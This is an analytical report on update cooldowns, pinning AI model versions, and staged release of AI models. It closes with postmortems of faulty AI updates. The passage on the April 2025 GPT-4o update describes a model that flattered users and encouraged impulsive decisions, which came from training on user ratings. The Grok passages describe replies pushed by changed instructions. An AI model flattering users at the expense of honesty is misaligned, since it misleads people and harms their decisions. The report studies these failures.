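Programmers download most packages from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript. Update tools check the registries for new versions and propose each one to the programmer. Some projects accept the proposals automatically, so a malicious version can spread before anyone has looked at it.

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack on packages that together had more than two billion weekly downloads. An attacker tricked one npm maintainer into giving away login details and published versions that redirected cryptocurrency payments. The registry removed those versions after about two hours.

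In November 2025, the programmer William Woodruff argued that projects should wait before adopting any new version, a delay known as a cooldown. Nesbitt reports that in eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined, the malicious version was available for less than a week. A seven-day wait would have blocked those eight, and by Woodruff's count a 14-day wait would have blocked nine.

Nesbitt counts five JavaScript package managers that added a cooldown within six months, and the main installers for Python and Ruby followed. Cooldowns range from two hours, for automatic updates to extensions of Microsoft's VS Code editor, to 21 days at the security company Snyk. In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default in Dependabot, its update tool (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

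Before that, programmers had to turn the wait on themselves, and few did. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. Ten months after the option became available, 135 of them (9%) had adopted it, and none had dropped it completely. Of the 75 that adopted it purely for security, 43 did so after an automatic checking tool warned them. Most chose seven days, probably because one such tool warns about anything shorter. If programmers mostly follow their tools' suggestions, GitHub's new default will lead far more projects to wait than the option did.

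A cooldown can also miss some of the ways new code arrives, as CrowdStrike's pin did. A programmer who installs a package by hand, outside the project, bypasses the project's setting. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) mentions an attack in which an old version of the pnpm package manager ignored the waiting period. The newest versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error if they don't recognise a setting.

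### The free-rider problem

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait to update rely on others to install a bad version first and suffer for it. Beattie and colleagues conceded the same point about patches in 2002.

For ordinary faults, delaying an update protects a customer only if enough others install it early. Suppose many small railways run 10,000 ticket machines between them, and each railway decides when to install version 8, which spoils one sale in 10,000. If 100 machines get version 8 on the first day, there is a 95% chance that the fault will show up within a day and a half, in time for railways that wait a week to avoid it. If only ten machines get it, reaching the same chance takes 15 days, and by then the railways that waited a week have installed the fault too. If every railway waits a week, all 10,000 machines get the fault on day seven.

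Malicious code is different because an expert or a scanner can recognise it without anyone having been harmed. In a forum thread about the essay, Woodruff accepted that cooldowns are a form of free-riding, but said they free-ride on security companies, which profit from finding malware quickly. Woodruff cited two recent attacks, on Trivy and LiteLLM, that scanning companies detected. There were victims, but Woodruff thought the discovery didn't depend on them.

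The essay instead proposes an upload queue, in which the registry would hold every new version for a few days while scanners, volunteers and the package's maintainers examined it. Nobody would have to configure anything, and even careless manual installations would be safe. An attacker who stole a maintainer's password could no longer reach users immediately. Debian has worked this way for decades, with a security team that speeds up urgent fixes. Registries would have to pay for similar work, and the essay suggests charging companies that want a faster review.

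*On dependency cooldowns* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that waiting works at all. The ten attackers Woodruff counted expected their targets to update quickly, so the count doesn't show what attackers would do if everyone waited. Attackers could make the malicious code lie dormant until the wait was over, or report a security flaw in the previous version so that people rushed to install the new one. The post argues instead that package managers should restrict what a package can do during installation, and that registries should require logins that resist phishing.

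GitHub based its default three-day cooldown on a review of 21 incidents, most of which a short wait could have stopped, but it acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors. The backdoor in xz, a compression program, went unnoticed for about five weeks in 2024. The false-flaw trick also remains possible because Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately.

That exemption exists because waiting is dangerous when attackers are already breaking into unpatched machines. Hex, Elixir's package manager, has a narrower exemption that lifts the wait for a package only if the version the project currently uses has a published security flaw or the package's maintainers have retired that version.

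Waiting a few days before installing an update seems worthwhile. Delaying routine updates does little harm, and even if an attack lies dormant, scanners get more time to read the code. Past attacks are good evidence that waiting would have stopped the quick ones. They are much weaker evidence about future attacks, now that a widely used tool waits by default.

### Fixed and moving names for AI models

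A company that builds a product on another developer's AI model names the model in each request it sends to that developer. Some names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, include a date and stay with one version. Developers can point other names to newer versions. Google pointed gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. Customers who use such a name get the newer model without changing anything.

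Customers who request a model by version number don't always get that version. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, it declared the model deprecated, meaning due for replacement, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists an announcement of automatic routing for Gemini 4 Argon on 1 December, seven weeks after that model's general release.

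Even a true version pin keeps only the model's weights constant. In February 2026, several generations of Gemini failed at the same time because of one safety filter, so staying on an older model did not protect customers.

### Retirement dates

Keeping an old model available takes computing capacity that the developer wants for new ones, so customers can pin an AI model only for a limited time. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but reserves the right to give less for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice, and for most current models it also rules out retirement within about a year of release. A reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle* on Google's developer forum gives two weeks as the minimum notice for preview models, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview got only 11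 days.

| Developer | Notice | Example | Requests after the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, or 3 for specialised and image models; previews may get 2 weeks | GPT-5, from 11 June to 11 December 2026 | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 | Fail |
| Google | 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 18 February to 1 June 2026 | Fail, or go to a newer model |

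OpenAI's own list includes some shorter notice periods. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months later. Some customers may be able to keep a model longer by paying for dedicated capacity.

When a model is retired, every program that still requests it fails on the same day, however reliably it ran before. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of Make, a service for automating office tasks, that any automation still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would stop working after that date.

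Retiring old versions also pushes customers who were spread across several versions onto one. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" version of each on 14 January, and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four. If customers were evenly divided among the four and all followed the advice, the effective number of versions would fall from four to one.

Customers don't have to switch at the same time. OpenAI advises them to run typical requests through both models and compare the results before they switch. A customer with 60 days to switch could also send 1% of its requests to the new model, then 10%, as in a staged rollout. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, which offers Anthropic's Claude models, sets its own retirement dates for them, so Claude customers may not all face the same deadline.

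People who use a chatbot app have much less control. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT's menu on 13 February 2026, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026). GPT-4o accounted for 0.1% of daily traffic at the time. Companies that paid for direct access could keep using both models for another 11 months, but ChatGPT users could not stay on GPT-4o.

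### Do different models fail differently?

Pinning helps a fleet only if the old version works where the new one fails. For AI models, researchers can test this by giving two models the same questions and comparing their mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was 97% for two models in Meta's Llama family, one of which was built on a close relative of the other. Across 349 models, the rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, which is discouraging because customers tend to choose accurate models.

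The 97% figure is for only one pair of models, and a high figure doesn't mean that the two models get the same questions wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that reflects both whether two models get the same questions wrong and whether they give the same wrong answers. Each model answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. The measure excludes the pairs in which both are right, then calculates the share of the remaining pairs in which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose one model gives a certain wrong answer four times out of five, the other gives it three times, and their remaining answers are correct. Both are right in 2 of the 25 pairs, and both give the same wrong answer in 12, so the result is 12/23, or 52%. A customer could calculate this for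 a pinned model and its replacement.

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. Among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the error only as much as averaging this many independent forecasts would:

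3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

For three people with a correlation of 0.2, the result is 2.1. The comparison with people is rough, because the human figures come from earlier research and a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the gap is large enough that models from three companies clearly provide much less variety than you would expect from three.

None of these comparisons tests successive versions from one developer. Versions built on the same base model probably share most of their errors, as the two Llama models did, while a model the developer has trained from scratch may differ more. Pinning does not protect a customer from errors that both versions share, but it does prevent changes specific to the newer version, such as a new tone or more frequent refusals, from reaching the customer until the older model's retirement date.

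## How new AI model versions reach users

A customer who pins a model version keeps the same weights, but the developer can still change each of several other components that affect the answer a user sees.

### The layers of a deployed AI system

The model's weights produce the text of an answer. A system prompt, placed before the user's question, gives written instructions about such things as tone and forbidden topics. Safety classifiers, usually smaller AI models, check questions and answers for dangerous material. Serving software distributes requests among the servers and returns the answers. Tools let the model search the web, run code or operate other programs.

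According to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to refuse prohibited help with cyberattacks, and classifiers check each answer as the model writes it. If they detect a possible violation in a high-risk case, the system may pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. The user never sees an answer that the larger model judges unacceptable. A bad classifier can therefore block or delay answers even when nothing is wrong with the model's weights.

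Developers publish little about how fast they change each layer. The times in this table are estimates, based on how large online services distribute similar changes.

| Layer | Fastest route to everyone | Normally staged? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Seconds if enough servers have already loaded them, otherwise hours | Yes, often by customer group or subscription |
| System prompt | Seconds | Unclear |
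| Safety classifiers | Seconds for a new setting, longer for a new classifier | Not always |
| Serving software | Minutes | Usually, like other server programs |
| Tools | Seconds, if the tool runs on a server | Depends on who runs the tool |

A new model version can reach all users quickly even though its weights are large files. Suppose a developer has 1,000 servers, each needs ten minutes to load new weights, and only 5% can be out of service at once. Replacing the old version on those servers takes 20 batches, or 3 hours and 20 minutes. With a blue-green deployment, the developer loads the new version on a second set of servers first and can then redirect every request to it within seconds.

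A system prompt is more like the data files and firewall rules that broke CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's fleets. It is short and easy to edit, and changing it seems less risky than releasing new weights. Suppose a model sometimes confuses units when it gives drug doses, and one line of the prompt tells it to use milligrams. If someone deletes that line to shorten the prompt, the change can reach every conversation at once, and wrong doses can appear in any of them. The failure would come partly from the edit and partly from the weights, which already had this weakness when they passed their rollout.

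Companies that build products on a model usually write their own system prompts, so a change to the prompt in the developer's own app doesn't affect them. Changes to a shared classifier still affect them, as when one safety filter disrupted several generations of Gemini in February 2026.

Outdated software on a user's computer can also delay access to a new model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT*, the command-line version of Codex, the company's coding agent, needs version 0.144.0 or later to run GPT-5.6 and 0.153.0 or later to run GPT-6 Astra. People who haven't updated stay on an older model. This spreads out the release, but OpenAI doesn't control who gets the new model first.

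Two people can also use the same weights with different safeguards. Since 6 October 2026, security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks have been able to apply for one of three access tiers with fewer blocking classifiers (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Their experience is weak evidence of how often the ordinary classifiers would block other users' harmless requests.

### From employees to general release

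A new model usually goes to the developer's staff first. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave employees an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It first spent 24 hours checking whether the model behaved as intended, a step it had not taken before using any earlier model internally. The company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April.

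Internal use can also produce health signals. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, reports that high-severity misalignment alerts in Google's internal coding environments fell by almost 80% with Gemini 4 Carbon. These alerts indicate behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. The fall is encouraging, but it could also mean that the monitoring catches fewer of the new model's mistakes.

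Selected outsiders test the model next, or at the same time. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI hired experts to attack the safeguards. It also ran automated attacks for more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that defeat the safeguards on many subjects. At Google, a committee called the Launch Review forum approves each model release, according to the company's responsibility report (Google (2026)).

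A limited group of customers then gets access. GPT-5.6 went to about 20 companies on 26 June 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The wider release followed 13 days later, on 9 July, according to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Google gave Carbon to selected cyber defenders on 28 October and, also after 13 days, to paying developers, businesses and some subscribers on 10 November.

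In an ordinary staged rollout, the new version would next receive a growing percentage of traffic, but AI developers rarely publish the percentages or how long they wait at each stage before expanding. OpenAI's help page instead describes a release by subscription plan. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three GPT-5.6 models, is "rolling out to eligible paid plans", and some business customers keep the old model menu until the new one reaches them.

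Subscribers are a poor canary group for everyone else, partly because they may ask different questions. People on the free plan also get a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which is smaller and has its own weights, so even a million trouble-free conversations with Sol don't show that Luna works.

A general release often excludes many people too. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* that consumers needed a subscription costing at least $100 a month in the US to use Carbon, and that Google limited daily use of the model in its search engine. Such prices and limits reduce exposure to a new model, whatever the reason for them.

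Developers also keep changing models after release. In August 2026, OpenAI updated two GPT-5.6 models, evaluated them again and kept the same safeguards. It measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use, and dangerous abilities at the highest, where the models perform best.

### Limiting who has access and limiting how many are exposed

"Staged release" has two meanings in AI. **Access staging** limits who can use a model, to prevent misuse or give defenders time to prepare. **Exposure staging** limits how many people a faulty model could harm while the developer looks for faults. The staged rollouts of ticket machine software, Cloudflare's firewall rules and CrowdStrike's data files are all exposure staging.

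The purpose of staging determines who should get the model first and when to expand. For access staging, the developer wants to start with people it trusts, while for exposure staging it wants people who resemble its other users, because a fault that affects only novices won't appear among experts. Good health signals alone don't justify ending access staging, because a perfectly reliable model may still be too dangerous to give to everyone.

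OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 established the practice of widening access to AI models in stages. GPT-2 wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. In February it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model with 1.5 billion in November. Between stages, OpenAI and its partners looked for misuse and studied how to detect machine-written text.

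Anyone could download each released version of GPT-2, so OpenAI limited the model's strength rather than the number of users. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, but this doesn't show whether the delay prevented any misuse. Two graduate students had already published their own copy of the full-sized model in August.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's Mythos Preview with GPT-2, another model withheld because of possible misuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that the fears about GPT-2 were reasonable but vague, while releasing Mythos could have given any paying customer attacks on every major operating system and browser. The evidence of danger was more concrete for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic and about 50 partners had used to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May.

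Anthropic gave the model to those partners through Project Glasswing, a program for securing important software. Amazon's cloud service also offered it, but in only one region, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains. Only organisations on an approved list could use the model there, so this was also access staging, although release in a single region resembles the first stage of an ordinary rollout.

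When Google restricted an earlier cybersecurity model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, it similarly wrote that limited access would give defenders a head start in fixing flaws before attackers could exploit them (Google DeepMind, 2026). Carbon also went first to selected defenders, and Google planned to expand access next through its Fairwind Program. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the program's membership at more than 650 partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says organisations must pass a background check, restrict the special cybersecurity models to their security teams, and keep track of that use.

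The GPT-5.6 preview was mainly meant to limit access, which the US government had asked OpenAI to do because of security concerns. OpenAI also used the preview to find out whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work. The approximately 20 companies in the preview could report some of those faults, but they were unlikely to attack the safeguards, so the preview was a weak test of whether the safeguards stopped misuse.

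| Release | Who had it first | Main purpose | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Everyone, but only the smallest version | Limiting access | Full model after nine months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 partners | Limiting access | More partners, no general release |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | About 20 companies | Limiting access, with some testing of safeguards | Wider release after 13 days |
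| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | Selected cyber defenders | Limiting access | Paying users after 13 days |

A head start helps only if defenders use it to install fixes. Anthropic wrote in May that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the main limit. Organisations often take weeks to fix even flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so a 13-day head start seems short for Carbon. But some defenders already had other AI tools for finding flaws, and Google kept safeguards on the model when it expanded access.

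The head start also ends when a competitor releases an equally capable model, because Anthropic's restrictions can delay only the use of its own. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely 93 days after the Mythos announcement. One test doesn't show that the two models are equally dangerous, and OpenAI says Sol is better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out a complete attack.

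Anthropic also planned to try new safeguards first on a less risky Opus model, according to a company statement quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Like a staged release, this limits the possible damage, but it does so by using a weaker model instead of a smaller group of users. A safeguard that works on the weaker model might still fail on Mythos, so it also needs to be tested there. When it expanded Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. Later Mythos models also went only to vetted organisations (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

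### How AI releases differ from ordinary software releases

Crash rates and response times can reveal faults in the serving software, but not in what the model writes. When a model recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, it returns the answer at the usual speed, with no error code. To detect bad answers, the developer needs other health signals, such as user ratings, refusal rates or the judgments of another model, and each of these misses some.

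The same question can also produce different answers, because the system normally chooses randomly among likely next words. A user may report a dangerous answer, and an engineer who asks the same question may get a safe one. If the model gives the dangerous answer 1% of the time, the engineer has to ask about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. After a repair, engineers need at least as many trials to be confident that the dangerous answer has become rarer.

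Rolling back a hosted model, which runs on servers that the developer controls, can be quick if the old weights are still loaded. But a rollback doesn't retract bad advice or undo what an AI agent has already done, such as sending emails or changing a customer's code.

The developer can also withdraw a hosted model from everyone. In June 2026, Anthropic took two models offline after a US government order that it disputed, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody can withdraw published weights this way. If OpenAI had removed GPT-2 from its website, people who had already downloaded the model would have kept it and could have passed it on. A fault also stays in each copy until its user installs a corrected version. Developers can reliably limit access to these models only before publication, which is a good reason to publish a weaker version first or offer the model only on their own servers for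 a while.

### Rules and commitments on staged release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels. In the GPT-5.6 system card, a report on the models' abilities and risks, OpenAI rated all three models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and adapted the safeguards to each model. Sol did not reach "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity, but OpenAI still gave the limits of its tests as a reason for a phased release. In the same announcement, it said that it was limiting the preview at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default. The framework alone therefore doesn't explain why only about 20 companies got access first.

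Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, although its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require it to. In the model's system card, Anthropic explained that it decided against general release because of the large increase in the model's abilities, and that it would use the findings to prepare later releases. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers both deployment mitigations for misuse and security against theft of model weights. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats trusted access as a separate safeguard from training, classifiers and monitoring.

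The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Staged access is one of the code's examples of measures that may be appropriate, according to the law firm BCLP, so a developer can choose other measures. Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, describes a version in which registered users first get access through the developer's servers, and the developer expands access after successful monitoring. This combines both kinds of staging, since it limits who can use the model and makes the next stage depend on what the developer observes.

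Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models, including by recalling a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall can end access to a hosted model, but if the weights have been published, it can stop only their official distribution and can't retrieve existing copies.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to new AI models. Fortune reports that companies could let the government examine a powerful new model for up to 30 days before broader release. The framework gives the government time to test a model but doesn't require the company to release it gradually afterwards.

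The government had already gone further with GPT-5.6 before the framework was finished. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to give it only to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the government later cleared the wide release. Google also took part in the voluntary testing with Carbon, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*.

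These rules and commitments mostly treat staging as protection against misuse. None seems to set a maximum size for the first group of ordinary users, a minimum bake time or a health signal that must trigger a rollback. Developers may have internal rules about these things, but outsiders can't check them. A company could therefore send a faulty system prompt to all its users in seconds without breaking any of these public commitments on staging.

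## AI model updates that went wrong and what the early stages showed

AI developers rarely publish what happens during a rollout, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each explained updates that made their products worse. The faults were in the models' answers, so crash and error rates gave little warning.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

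OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

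OpenAI's in-house expert testers tried the new version before launch, and a small number of users received it in an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different groups. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It also ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and safety. The results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

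None of the tests OpenAI required before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of favourable results despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout took about a day. OpenAI then watched for two days, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The faulty version was in use for up to five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week.

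### Claude's serving faults, August and September 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon Trainium, Nvidia GPU and Google TPU chips. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the software that serves the models.

The first bug began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for a coming feature that would let the model handle much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent more requests there, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so a person whose first message went to a wrong server usually stayed on it. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to a wrong server. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds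 were much less affected, with the share peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's and under 0.0004% on Google's.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on the TPU servers. The setting sometimes made very unlikely tokens (words or pieces of words) probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third involved the step that picks the next token from the most probable candidates. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU, sometimes removed the most probable candidate. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem, which also hid the compiler bug. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. Cloudflare's engineers had also removed a safeguard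 some weeks before their 2019 outage. The compiler bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic returned two affected models to the old code on 4 and 12 September, and a third as a precaution.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and performance measurements missed the decline that users noticed. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it can still finish a test task correctly after generating a bad token. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported. The three faults had different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints look like random variation. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. According to Anthropic's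 incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), detailed reports from users helped isolate the faults.

For its first 24 days, the routing fault affected a group about the size of a typical canary. But Anthropic didn't know the group existed and so had no reason to compare it with everyone else.

### Grok's instructions, May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt to require a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary or the names of a streaming service. xAI said the person had bypassed its review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. An xAI co-founder had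 also blamed a rogue employee for an unapproved prompt change in February.

At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated software that supplied Grok with instructions. The update brought back discontinued instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, keep replies engaging, and not fear offending "politically correct" people. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. Staff found the responsible lines by testing the instructions with different parts removed, then deleted the old code.

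Another change may have contributed. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI blamed the older lines, and outsiders can't check how much the old and new lines each contributed.

Both changes seem to have reached every user of the bot at once. A canary would almost certainly have exposed the May fault if anyone had read its replies. Even if just one reply in ten mentioned South Africa, someone reading 30 replies would have had a 96% chance of seeing at least one mention.

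### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, is the fullest account of a failure that year. It again describes three overlapping problems, this time in Claude Code and two related products. The problems did not affect customers who sent requests directly to the models.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Some users had complained of waits so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much faster answers on most tasks. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. The company reversed the change on 7 April.

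On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that was meant to save time and money by discarding the model's older reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept discarding reasoning at every later turn, so the model no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of them only on internal systems, made the bug harder to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

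The third problem was a line in the system prompt that limited the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, saw no decline and released it on 16 April with a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing prompt lines one by one, and one test showed a 3% drop with the line in place for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. They removed the line on 20 April.

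Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback.

### Pushed, latent and mixed failures in AI products

| Update | Kind of failure | Who it affected | Time until a fix or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Pushed | ChatGPT users generally | Up to 5 days |
| Claude, wrong servers | Mixed | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | 30 days |
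| Claude, stray characters | Pushed | Some requests to three models | Up to 8 days |
| Claude, missing tokens | Mixed | Some requests to at least one model, probably three | 10 to 18 days |
| Grok, May | Pushed | Users of the bot on X | Unclear |
| Grok, July | Mixed | Users of the bot on X | 16 hours |
| Claude Code, lower effort | Pushed | Users who kept the default | 34 days |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Latent, triggered in each session separately | Sessions left idle for over an hour | 15 days |
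| Claude Code, length limits | Pushed | Claude Code users | 4 days |

Among the mixed cases, the routine load-balancing change of August 2025 did damage only because some requests were already going to the wrong servers. Grok's old instructions were harmless until an update put them back into use.

The lost-reasoning bug had no effect until a user took a long break. Users take breaks at different times, so the bug never affected everyone at once, much like the railway's program that crashes when a passenger types an apostrophe. None of the nine cases was a latent defect that a shared date or load triggered everywhere at once.

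A canary received, or easily could have received, every one of the pushed faults. The difficulty was in recognising them.

### Choosing health signals for answers

User approval was a misleading measure of GPT-4o because the model's fault, flattering users, raised approval. OpenAI had trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then judged it by the same kind of ratings. A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would only have measured approval more precisely. CrowdStrike's validator had a similar weakness, since it checked data files against the definition that contained the mistake.

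A fall in user approval is still a good reason to stop a rollout, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI notes. Higher approval is weak evidence for continuing unless other signals agree. To measure flattery, a developer could ask a model the same factual question twice, once neutrally and once from a user who states a wrong answer, and count how often the model switches to the wrong answer. Grok's July instructions called for engaging replies, so a canary release that xAI judged by likes and responses might also have passed.

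Averaging over all requests can also hide a fault that affects only a few of them. Suppose users mark 2% of ordinary Claude answers as bad, and 10% of those from the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, the overall rate rises to only 2.064%. Detecting that rise takes about 760,000 ratings from before the fault and as many from after it, by the formula for comparing two error rates. When the share of misrouted requests peaks at 16%, the overall rate reaches 3.3%, and about 2,500 ratings from each period are enough. Comparing the two groups of servers directly takes only about 135 ratings from each, whatever share of the traffic they handle.

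The developer therefore needs to split its results by server group, chip type and product, as an operator does with a stratified canary. Splitting them by session age might also have exposed the lost-reasoning bug. Discarding the reasoning also prevented Claude Code from reusing stored work, which ordinary monitoring could have measured. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A canary that tracked how much computation resumed sessions used might have found the bug without anyone judging the quality of the answers.

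Some harm also takes longer to appear than any A/B test lasts. Suppose a chatbot tells a user every evening that a weak business plan is brilliant. The user gives good ratings for two weeks, the test ends, and the business fails six months later. In its first statement on GPT-4o, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use changes over time. A developer could keep a small group on the old version for months, release the new one to everyone else, and survey both groups later. The small group would have to wait for the new version's benefits, and since everyone else would already have it, the survey would mainly help the developer decide on later updates.

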